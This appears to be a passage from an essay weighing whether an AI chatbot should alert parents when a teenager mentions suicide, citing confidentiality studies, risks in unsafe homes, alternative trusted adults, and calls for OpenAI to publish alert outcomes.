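The case for alerts is strong because a parent can sit with a child, remove dangerous things from the house and drive to a hospital, and an assistant can do none of these. Laura Reiley made a similar complaint about the chatbot her adult daughter used, and the lack of alerts is even harder to defend when the user is a child. Medical practice also supports this, as doctors commonly tell adolescents at the start of a visit that they will keep things private unless someone is in danger. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care.

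The main drawback is that some young people will say less. In a 1997 trial by Carol Ford and colleagues, 562 California high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention it. Willingness to seek care in future rose from 53% to 67%. In the Australian survey of young people in therapy, fear about confidentiality was the most common reason for hiding suicidal thoughts.

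A difference of 7.5 percentage points is modest, and students imagining a visit to a doctor may respond differently from suicidal teenagers messaging a chatbot. Still, the loss would fall on the people the alerts are supposed to protect. A teenager who knows about the alerts can also learn to avoid them by using a second account, a different chatbot or vaguer words, and the parent would then receive no alert.

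Alerting parents could be dangerous in an unsafe home. Abuse is a well-established risk factor for suicidal behaviour, so teenagers who trigger alerts are probably more likely to have violent parents than teenagers in general. A gay teenager who isn't out to their parents might also have to explain the distress, even if the alert doesn't mention its cause. Sharing as little as possible reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because even "your child may be in danger" can lead parents to demand an explanation.

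A better system would let reviewers contact someone other than the parent when a conversation suggests that a parent is the threat. Teenagers could choose that person in advance, as adolescents in Cheryl King's programme nominated adults to support them. A grandmother or a teacher would often be a good choice. The company would have to check that the contact was a suitable adult, and it might need a parent's consent, which would be hard to get in the homes where the option matters most.

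In most cases the assistant should also tell the teenager before an alert goes out, and offer to help them speak to the parent first. The alert would then give them a reason to have a conversation they were already dreading. The exceptions are when the warning could provoke a dangerous act or when a delay of a few minutes could matter.

OpenAI could settle some of this argument by publishing how many alerts it sends, how many parents considered them justified, and how often a parent's response made things worse. It should also ask the teenagers, since a parent who reacted badly is unlikely to report it. If teenagers suddenly mentioned suicide less often after their accounts were linked, that would be a warning sign, though it could also mean they had started talking to their parents.
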